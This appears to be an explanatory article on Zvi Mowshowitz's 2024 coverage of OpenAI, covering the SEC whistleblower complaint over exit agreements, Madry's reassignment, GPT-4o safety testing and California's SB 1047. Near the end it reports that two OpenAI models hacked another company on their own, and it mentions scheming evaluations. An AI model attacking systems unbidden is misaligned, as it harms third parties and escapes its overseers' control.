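# Zvi Mowshowitz on OpenAI in summer 2024: the SEC whistleblowers, Aleksander Madry and SB 1047

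## Background: the newsletter, the company and the bill

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. In July and August 2024 his newsletter followed three disputes about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the company's staff contracts. OpenAI had reassigned Aleksander Madry, the head of its Preparedness team, which tested its models for catastrophic risks. It had also publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the same kind of risk. In all three disputes, people outside OpenAI wanted a way to find out how it handled the dangers of its products.

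### The newsletter

Mowshowitz publishes a very long, numbered post on AI every week on Substack and copies it to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. Under recurring headings, he quotes news stories, official statements and social media, and gives his opinion of each passage, sometimes in a line and sometimes point by point. In *AI #78* (August 2024), a typical post, he quotes in full a statement by the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi against SB 1047, then says that she offered appeals to authority and no concrete criticism. He writes separate posts on subjects that need more space.

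Mowshowitz quotes at length, so readers can check his judgments against the original text more easily than with most commentary. But he chooses what to quote, and he often relies on a single account. In June 2024, for example, he described OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner based on a podcast interview with Aschenbrenner himself. He warned that this was one side of the story, then drew severe conclusions about OpenAI, conditional on the account being true.

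He is also a partisan who wanted SB 1047 to pass, and he thinks that AI smarter than people may come soon and could kill everyone. In his *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024) he accused the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Meta of leading a deliberately dishonest campaign against the bill. The guide also lists three reasons for opposing it that he would respect: disbelief in catastrophic harm from AI, opposition to regulation on principle, and the view, which few opponents would say they hold, that companies should deploy AI even where they negligently enable a catastrophe.

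Mowshowitz's own account is the only source on his funding. He says he wrote without pay for several years and could make the newsletter his full-time job because "a few anonymous donors" gave him unconditional support. He says they have never tried to influence him, but because they are anonymous, readers cannot check whether any of them had a stake in these disputes. He also takes paid subscriptions and tips. In the same post, he mentions buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and says he doubts the bill would hurt their price.

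### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) over time. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. A non-disclosure agreement in the same papers banned them from revealing confidential information, including the existence of the agreement itself, so those who signed could not explain their silence. Employees who refused to sign stood to lose equity that had already vested, often worth millions of dollars. The practice appears to go back to 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI.

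Daniel Kokotajlo brought to light the non-disparagement agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. He had worked on forecasting for two years on the company's governance and safety teams, and he resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to build artificial general intelligence responsibly. He declined to sign the agreement, and on 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that the equity he expected to forfeit was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put it at $1.7 million to $2 million. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still limited what he could say.

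On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the exit agreements in Vox. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he "did not know this was happening". Within days Vox published the April 2023 incorporation papers for the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. Piper read them as giving the company sweeping power over that equity. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed the papers, which doesn't prove that he had read the clauses but makes it harder to excuse his not knowing about them.

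OpenAI backed down on 23 May, writing to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from those papers and to release former staff from it unless the obligation was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

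In *OpenAI #8* (June 2024), Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend to enforce" the agreements, which is weaker than revoking them. That is a fair complaint about the message to former staff, but OpenAI also mentioned releasing them in its public statement. It is unclear how many people were released. AIWI counts five who have publicly confirmed their release, while an estimate on LessWrong suggests that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. OpenAI also kept leverage over former employees because its shares do not trade on a public market, so they depend on sales that the company organises. Piper reported that OpenAI had threatened to exclude people from those sales.

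### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo helped organise it. William Saunders, a research engineer, also signed. He had left OpenAI in February after three years there, most recently on the Superalignment team, and has since joined Anthropic, a rival company. OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

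Their argument starts from a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal, because nobody had yet regulated it. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- to drop any ban on criticism that concerns risk, and not to punish such criticism through a person's equity;
- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
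- to let staff raise concerns in public, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened for staff that spring. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on social media that he accepted the spirit of the letter but thought the demand about confidential information was "obviously crazy", since it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement. He argued that laboratories had tolerated employees who loudly voiced worries about AI in public because those employees could be trusted with secrets.

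Mowshowitz partly agreed with him. He thought the other demands should be uncontroversial, but that protecting people who publish confidential material was "asking a lot" and not obviously a good idea. He suggested that in a true emergency, a person may have to break the rules and accept the consequences. The dispute over the contracts went to the SEC in July.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published a policy on catastrophic risk, the Preparedness Framework, as a "beta" in December 2023. Under that version, OpenAI was to test its models for dangerous capabilities in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomous action. It would grade each model in each area as low, medium, high or critical. It could release a model only if the grade, after safeguards, was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if the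 grade was high or lower. The company's leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them. The framework was voluntary, and OpenAI could change it at will.

### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required a safety plan of this general kind. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses passed it at the end of August 2024, and the governor vetoed it in September. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (2024), Wiener's office called the veto a setback for oversight. The account below follows the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and notes where Mowshowitz's slightly earlier guide differs.

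The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training both used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power costing more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027, a state agency could change the operations threshold, but changing the dollar threshold, other than for inflation, would take a new law. Mowshowitz expected computing to become cheap enough that any $100 million model would exceed 10^26 operations. Lowering the operations threshold would then cover no additional models, so in practice the agency could only use its power to exempt some.

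Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, would be responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible after any smaller amount of fine-tuning. The final text is less clear, because its definition of a "derivative", read literally, includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This may be a drafting error.

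The duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following, if a covered model caused or materially enabled it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
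- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers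 had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Mowshowitz called SB 1047 at heart a transparency bill, and wrote in his short summary that companies would have to publish their safety test results and an assessment of catastrophic risk. The final text required developers to publish only their safety protocol and the auditor's report, both in redacted form. They also had to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, keep those records, and send the risk assessment to the attorney general.

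SB 1047's central duty was for developers to take "reasonable care" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. This is the ordinary negligence standard in US law. It means the care a sensible person would take in the circumstances, weighing the burden of precautions against their benefits. A court would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies, but none of these factors would be conclusive.

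Enforcement fell mainly to the attorney general, who could sue a developer for penalties and damages. An employee harmed by a breach of the bill's whistleblower rules could also ask a court for a temporary order against the employer, and existing rights to sue for negligence remained. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which came to at least $10 million for any covered model. For later violations it was 30%. Under the Legislature's text, these penalties required either an imminent threat to public safety or actual harm, meaning death, bodily injury, property damage or theft, with no minimum. Mowshowitz writes in parts of his guide that fines would follow only a critical harm, which makes the bill look weaker than it was. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction before any harm had occurred.

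The bill's whistleblower section is directly relevant to OpenAI's exit agreements. It would have barred developers from using terms of employment to stop an employee from telling the attorney general or the labor commissioner about a breach of the safety rules, or about an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if no one had broken a law. This would have closed much of the gap the "right to warn" signatories had described, but it protected only disclosure to officials and gave employees no right to go to the press.

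### The August amendments

Wiener made the last large round of changes on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill, listed them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Possible without harm | Only after harm or at imminent risk |
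| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |
| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar threshold | $10 million, which no agency can change |
| Safety protocols | Sent to the Division | Published with redactions |
| Computing prices | A uniform price schedule | No such rule |

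Many of the changes followed requests from Anthropic, which had offered to support the bill if the Legislature amended it. Mowshowitz counted six major requests, of which the company got three in full and two more mostly. It failed to remove the rule that operators of large computing clusters must identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

Mowshowitz fully welcomed some of the changes, such as the end of the pricing rule. He saw others as concessions needed to pass the bill. Removing the Frontier Model Division left the state without its own body to build up expertise, and removing early fines meant that a reckless company might gamble. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who still supported the bill, complained that the state could now use it only after something very bad had happened. Mowshowitz thought that too bleak, given the published protocols and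 the possibility of an injunction, but he accepted that there was a real risk of companies gambling.

Mowshowitz thought the amendments made SB 1047 more likely to pass and improved its ratio of benefits to costs, but reduced its net benefit. He believed the benefits of the stronger provisions that were removed had outweighed their costs.

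## The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC

On 1 July 2024 the lawyer Stephen Kohn wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, on behalf of "one or more" anonymous current or former employees of OpenAI. He asked the commission to investigate contracts that he believed illegally discouraged staff and investors from reporting wrongdoing to the government. His clients had filed a formal complaint in June, with copies of contracts attached, and in the seven-page letter he urged the commission to act quickly. Kohn (2024) argued in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that restrictions on AI workers were especially dangerous because the government depends on insiders to police a new technology.

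Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower issues, also had a copy of the letter, and his office gave it to reporters. The Washington Post made it public on 13 July in *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024).

The complaint and its exhibits are still secret. Kohn's law firm explained in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024) that the details had to stay confidential to protect the investigation. So the public has only a lawyer's description of the contracts, written to persuade a regulator.

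### The four allegations

Kohn listed four violations in the letter and cited earlier SEC cases in support of each.

| Alleged violation | Cases Kohn cited |
|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses with no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC | Brink's (2022) |
| A need for OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | KBR (2015), BlueLinx (2016), Guggenheim Securities (2021), Brink's (2022) |
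| A duty to keep the agreements secret, although they themselves broke securities law | J.P. Morgan Securities (2024) |
| A waiver of the payments that Congress created for whistleblowers | BlueLinx and Health Net (2016), BlackRock and HomeStreet (2017), Gaia (2023) |

The secrecy allegation matches a clause reproduced in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post about which former employees had signed the exit papers. The clause makes the signer keep the terms confidential "now and forever". The waiver gives employees less reason to risk their careers by reporting to the SEC, because they give up the 10% to 30% of penalties that a whistleblower could otherwise receive for a useful tip in a case that brings in more than $1 million.

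Kohn wanted the SEC to demand every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, including those with investors. He also asked it to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make the company tell past and present staff that they were free to report. He expected OpenAI to reply that it had already changed its exit papers in May. The letter mentions "prior NDAs", and Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the agreements were still in force. Kohn argued that this didn't matter. The SEC had punished the engineering contractor KBR for a form that predated the law in question, even though KBR agreed to correct it and contact those who had signed.

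Kohn also told The Washington Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. His letter does not list this more alarming claim among its four violations. He said the contracts threatened "severe sanctions" for disclosing company information and did not acknowledge the right to take it to the government. He seems to have inferred the threat of prosecution from what the contracts left out, and the same trade secret law protects people who confidentially report suspected crimes to officials.

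### OpenAI's response and Grassley's questions

Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman for OpenAI, told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. She did not dispute Kohn's account of the older contracts. Outsiders could not check the policy at the time because, according to AIWI, OpenAI published it only in October 2024. The policy recognises the right to report to agencies such as the SEC, but such a policy doesn't by itself cancel a signed contract that forbids those reports.

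Grassley said when the letter came out that OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers. His staff spoke to the company on 19 and 29 July and asked for records. Grassley (2024) then wrote to Altman on 1 August with three questions, to be answered by 15 August:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, with copies of the new versions;
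- how many requests it had received since 2023 from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had allowed each one;
- how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how they had ended.

The question about requests was a good test of the allegation about prior consent. If staff believed they needed permission to speak to the government, some of them would probably have asked for it. But a count of zero would have been ambiguous, because frightened employees might not have asked.

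Grassley mistakenly wrote in his letter that OpenAI employees had admitted to the Post that the company "skirted" safety protocols when it tested its model GPT-4o. The employee who used that word was denying that the company had done this, though he conceded that the schedule was squeezed. OpenAI assured another group of senators that summer that it had updated its documents on non-disparagement.

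### Mowshowitz's argument in AI #73

Mowshowitz discussed the complaint on 18 July in *AI #73*, which he titled "Openly Evil AI", a nickname he used for OpenAI.

Mowshowitz noted that the SEC fines companies whose confidentiality clauses merely lack an exemption for reports to the SEC. He repeated a joke by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who described a trade in which you find the confidentiality clause in your employment contract, circle it in red, write a dollar sign next to it and send it in as a complaint. Mowshowitz found such cases a little petty, but he argued that OpenAI's contracts were different because they required employees to get written permission before going to federal authorities and took away any award that followed. He called this "explicitly saying no to whistleblowing" and considered it plainly illegal. He was astonished that anyone would put such terms in writing,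 and he expected a great many fines.

Mowshowitz said that all of this depended on the whistleblowers telling the truth, and that a factual error in the complaint seemed unlikely. That condition is reasonable, but it doesn't address the main uncertainty. Even if Kohn's clients gave him real contracts and he described them in terms that securities lawyers would accept, the contracts might not have mentioned whistleblowers.

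### Rule 21F-17 and private companies

The complaint is based on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which the commission adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed after the 2008 crash. The rule bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

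The SEC has read those words broadly. In its first case under the rule, KBR paid $130,000 over the wording of its form, although the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had silenced. More recent penalties have been far larger. Law360 mentions $18 million from a unit of JPMorgan Chase in 2024, over confidentiality agreements with clients, and $35 million from the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023. Activision had required departing employees to tell it if a regulator contacted them, although its settlement also covered failures in how it tracked workplace complaints.

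Some readers of Mowshowitz's post wondered why the SEC would have any say over OpenAI, whose shares don't trade on an exchange. The rule applies to any "person", which includes a private company. Private companies also issue securities, as OpenAI does to its investors and staff, and can defraud the holders just as listed companies can. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) also states that the rule covers private companies.

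In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. The agreements let departing employees file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any monetary award for doing so. The SEC treated that waiver alone as an impediment to whistleblowing. The case is about as strong a precedent for the SEC's jurisdiction over private companies as a settlement can be, and the waiver is close to the one Kohn alleged.

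The rule protects reports of securities violations, so it does less for someone worried about AI safety than Kohn's letter might suggest. An employee could report that OpenAI misled investors about its safety testing, but may have nothing to report under the rule if they think a model is dangerous and the company has been candid about it. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Employees File Complaint Alleging Violations of SEC Regulations* (2024) raised this problem two days after the letter became public. The group, which lobbied for AI regulation, also argued that the retaliation protections in Dodd-Frank and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an earlier law on corporate fraud, do not cover employees of private AI companies. That seems too strong for Dodd-Frank, whose ban on retaliation applies to any employer once a person has reported a securities violation to the SEC. But staff whose only concern was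 safety did face the gap in the law that the "right to warn" signatories had described.

### An express ban or a missing exemption?

The most important objection to Mowshowitz came from the comments under his post on LessWrong. One reader, who stressed that he was not a lawyer, thought that Kohn's letter sounded like the usual complaint about a missing exemption, restated in the language of the SEC's legal theory. He made up a clause to show how this could happen. In simplified form it runs:

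> The employee will not reveal confidential information to anyone without the company's consent. If the employee does, the company may seek every available legal penalty and reclaim any payment received for the information.

The word "anyone" in such a clause includes the SEC, although the clause doesn't mention the government and its drafter was probably thinking of an engineer who sells secrets to a competitor. On that reading, employees need the company's consent to speak to a federal authority, the company may reclaim a whistleblower award, and the legal penalties amount to a threat against people who report crimes. A lawyer could therefore list a consent requirement and a waiver of awards, as Kohn did, and be accurate by the SEC's standards.

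A clause saying that employees may not contact any government agency without permission and give up all whistleblower awards would also break Rule 21F-17. Unlike the first version, it would show that somebody at OpenAI had thought about whistleblowers and decided to stop them. Mowshowitz's astonishment makes sense only if OpenAI had written something like this.

Kohn's own citations favour the reader's interpretation on consent. He cited KBR as a precedent for a company "requiring prior consent" to disclose information to federal authorities. KBR's form barred witnesses in internal investigations from discussing their interviews without the law department's authorisation, but did not mention federal authorities. If that form counts as requiring prior consent, so does a lot of ordinary corporate boilerplate. Kohn's allegation about non-disparagement is explicitly about an omission, and his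 remark about criminal prosecution seems to be as well.

The waiver of awards is harder to explain away. On this point, Kohn cited the cases of BlueLinx and BlackRock, which had put waivers of monetary recovery in their separation agreements. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter first thought the news showed OpenAI crossing a new line, but later decided that the talk of criminal threats was probably exaggerated. The commenter still thought the waiver looked quite bad on its own.

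In one separation agreement that OpenAI used, the departing employee promises not to file any complaint over the claims that the agreement settles, except for claims before a government agency that the law does not let people waive. The employee may still file charges with agencies and give them information, but gives up any money from such claims. It is unclear whether Kohn's clients submitted this version or another, and they may also have submitted the confidentiality agreements that staff signed on joining.

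If this agreement is typical, Mowshowitz was wrong about the ban, because the text preserves the right to go to an agency. He was at least partly right about the money, because the text expressly waives recovery. The drafter may have been thinking of employment disputes, in which an agency can recover back pay for a worker, rather than SEC awards. That defence would probably not have protected OpenAI, since the SEC fined Monolith for an agreement that also preserved the right to complain but waived the proceeds.

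Another commenter suggested that OpenAI had used a standard Silicon Valley contract without consulting the kind of lawyer a bank would have hired. That could plausibly explain the missing exemption. It is less reassuring about the exit papers as a whole, because their threat to vested equity went well beyond an omission. Still, harsh terms about criticism are weak evidence that OpenAI planned to keep people from the SEC. On the public evidence, OpenAI probably broke the rule, but Mowshowitz had no good basis for his confidence that it had done so explicitly.

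### The comparison with Anthropic

In the same post, Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's terms with an agreement between Anthropic and Neel Nanda, a researcher now at Google DeepMind who had signed the "right to warn" letter. Nanda had published the agreement's main clauses. It resembled OpenAI's papers in that each side promised not to disparage the other and to keep the agreement's existence secret. But the non-disparagement clause expressly allowed either party to make protected disclosures under British employment law, report crimes to the police and regulatory breaches to regulators, and take part in investigations.

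Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic had offered Nanda something in return for signing and had paid for an independent lawyer to act for him. OpenAI, by Mowshowitz's account, made demands and threats, and tried to keep departing employees from getting legal advice.

The comparison shows that a company can write a clear exemption in a few lines. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has better character than OpenAI. Nanda's agreement, unlike OpenAI's American contracts, refers to Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, which voids any term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. The act also generally requires employees to get independent advice before signing away statutory claims, and employers commonly pay for it. So the exemption and the lawyer may reflect British practice more than Anthropic's generosity.

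Anthropic had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. According to AIWI, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. The two companies have since ended up fairly close. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety, and gave OpenAI 7. But as of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

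### What came of the complaint

Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, which may mean only that it had acknowledged receipt. The SEC told Law360 that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. AIWI wrote in 2026 that it knew of no publicly disclosed action by the SEC. As of December 2026, no action is known, including the fines that Mowshowitz expected.

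That silence is little evidence of whether Kohn was right. The SEC does not normally announce when it opens or drops an investigation, and Gensler left in January 2025, when a new administration took over. The commission may have judged that OpenAI had fixed the problem, or it may never have looked closely. It generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so it could still act on agreements signed in the last years that OpenAI used the old exit papers.

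In May 2025, Grassley, by then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with support from both parties. The bill would ban retaliation against people who report AI risks and make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against them. It would cover good-faith reports of security vulnerabilities, among other things, so employees would no longer have to tie a safety concern to a securities violation to be protected. Workers who suffered retaliation could sue in federal court despite an arbitration clause and recover legal fees and double back pay.

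California enacted narrower whistleblower rules in SB 53 in September 2025. The federal bill was still before Congress when AIWI wrote in 2026, and it will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

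## Madry's move from Preparedness and the senators' questions

Besides the SEC complaint about whether staff were free to report problems, OpenAI faced disputes that summer over how it tested its models and how much it spent on safety. These disputes began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. It was the first real test of the company's Preparedness Framework.

### The testing of GPT-4o

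On 12 July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the framework's tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told the paper that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet the launch date, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

A representative of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. He had anticipated the problem and in April agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and had evaluators in several cities ready to start, at a cost of hundreds of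 thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that advises the leadership on the test results, that it would have little time to review them. Lindsey Held, speaking for the company, denied that it had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

Mowshowitz covered the story on 18 July, in the same post as the SEC complaint. He had never thought GPT-4o was dangerous, because it was not much smarter than GPT-4, which OpenAI had tested for months. But he argued that a company must run the checks even when it expects a model to pass, because that is how it finds out whether the model is more dangerous. He refused to believe that anyone could test a frontier model adequately in a week, which he thought left time only for automated and superficial checks.

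Mowshowitz's argument that OpenAI owed the checks is sound, but his certainty about the week of testing is harder to defend. He quoted the passage about practice runs but left out the fallback plan, under which the team had already tested a version close to the final model and OpenAI had something else to launch if the results were bad. However, outsiders don't know how close the two versions were, and the plan didn't give the Safety Advisory Group any more time to consider the results.

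Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, was less bothered by the rush than by what OpenAI had failed to publish. He thought testing a recent version of a model could be acceptable if the tests left a wide enough safety margin, though he noted that OpenAI's framework seemed to rely on testing the final version. OpenAI had promised a public scorecard showing a model's risk level in each category, and it had told the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety evaluations of significant new models. At launch it disclosed only that GPT-4o scored no higher than medium in any category. A "Risk Scorecard" labeled "Updated May 8, 2024" appeared on the model's web page in late July, but it gave only an overall rating.

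Mowshowitz passed on these findings on 8 August in *AI #76*. He agreed that OpenAI had broken its commitments and had not admitted it. He thought its choices were reasonable in practice because GPT-4o was not a large advance over GPT-4. But he also thought that a company making exceptions to its safety rules has to be open about them.

The same day, OpenAI published the model's system card, a report on its testing, with the missing ratings and most of the detail Stein-Perlman had wanted. The ratings were low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. Two outside testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, had examined the model, though only after its release. Apollo thought it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These findings support Mowshowitz's hunch that GPT-4o was not dangerous. They also narrow the charge against OpenAI, which clearly published its results almost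 three months late but may not have broken any commitment about the testing itself.

### Madry's reassignment

On 23 July The Information reported that OpenAI had moved Madry out of Preparedness the week before. Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had set up the team in 2023. OpenAI's leaders told staff that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", doing fundamental work on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told the outlet that the new job looked far less prominent than the old one.

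CNBC confirmed the move through its own sources in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, which appeared on NBC Connecticut's site. OpenAI added in the report that Madry would still do core safety work. CNBC stressed that the decision came less than a week before five senators wrote to Altman about safety. The timing means little, because the senators wrote after the decision, cited only older news stories and did not mention Madry. The Washington Post's story on GPT-4o came out just before the reassignment and could have played a part, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

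Altman objected to The Information's headline that OpenAI had "removed" Madry. He said that Madry was starting an important research project and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng would take over Preparedness. Weng already led the Safety Systems team, which worked mostly on the safety of current products.

Mowshowitz wrote one short paragraph about the matter in his weekly post of 25 July. He gave both versions and said Altman had not explained why or how the change happened. "If there was more benefit of the doubt there would be nothing here," he wrote. This was restrained for him, and about right given what people outside the company knew.

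Later events make the promotion story more believable than it was in July. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, and reasoning soon became the main line of research across the industry. So OpenAI had moved Madry to a subject it cared about a great deal, though it is unclear how senior he was there.

But Madry's move could be good for him and still be a loss for Preparedness. One former senior employee, speaking anonymously, gave Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, the opinion that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". The team's first big test without him, o1-preview, went better than GPT-4o had, at least in public. OpenAI published the model's system card on the day of release, with a rating for each category and results from outside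 testers. It rated o1-preview medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, up from low for GPT-4o.

### Who has led Preparedness since

The new arrangement did not last. Candela became head of the team, and Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard in 2020, ran it day to day. Weng left OpenAI in November 2024. Candela stepped down as head in the spring of 2025, again without a public announcement from the company. In April he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare team.

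OpenAI told Obsolete that it had divided the Preparedness work among several teams and put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired the group, and its leadership would rotate every year. OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025, and in February 2026 Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic, had taken the post, which had apparently been empty for most of a year.

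Turnover was high among OpenAI's other safety leaders too. In May 2024 the company put five of its technical and policy experts on a new Safety and Security Committee, alongside members of the board. By April 2025 three of the five, Madry, Weng and John Schulman, had left or changed jobs, leaving only the head of security and the chief scientist in similar roles.

Schulman, a co-founder who had taken charge of what remained of the Superalignment work, left for Anthropic in early August 2024. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area". In *AI #76* Mowshowitz found this implausible, because few people were better placed than Schulman to improve safety at OpenAI. Farewell notes do tend to be polite, but Schulman also left Anthropic after about six months, to join a company Murati had founded, which makes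 it harder to treat his first departure as a judgment on OpenAI.

The quality of the testing matters more than who holds which job, and the evidence about that quality is mixed. OpenAI published a second version of the framework in April 2025, shortly after Obsolete asked it about Candela. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, broadly welcomed the update but pointed out that OpenAI had quietly dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned to be better at dangerous tasks. The Financial Times had reported the week before that the company had cut testing times from months to days, a description OpenAI's spokesperson thought unfair.

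By 2026 OpenAI's models were more dangerous. Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's later AI law, in how it handled the release, and OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In July two OpenAI models hacked another company on their own. Safety experts told Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, that those models may have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. Mowshowitz's argument that OpenAI should do the checks whatever result people expect was a point of principle when applied to GPT-4o, but it has practical importance for models like these.

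### The senators' twelve questions

On 22 July 2024 five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman with twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They were four Democrats, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, and Angus King, an independent who sits with them. OpenAI's Jason Kwon answered on 31 July, almost two weeks before their deadline.

In *AI #76*, Mowshowitz complained that Kwon should have answered the senators' list of questions with a list of answers, but had instead sent general statements that were supposed to contain them. He went through the reply and worked out what Kwon had effectively answered on each point.

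| | What the senators asked | The answer, as Mowshowitz read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will OpenAI honour its promise of 20% of computing power for safety research, and how? | Yes, but with a false account of the promise, and no steps or percentage |
| 2 | Will it confirm that it won't enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes |
| 3 | Will it drop other terms that could penalise critics, such as exclusion from share sales? | No comment |
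| 4 | How can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have any done so about cybersecurity? | They can complain anonymously; no answer on whether they have |
| 5 | How does it protect its models and research from theft? | Access limits, technical controls and generalities |
| 6 | Does it follow the non-retaliation rules it sets for its suppliers? | No comment or commitment |
| 7 | Can independent experts test its systems before release? | Yes |
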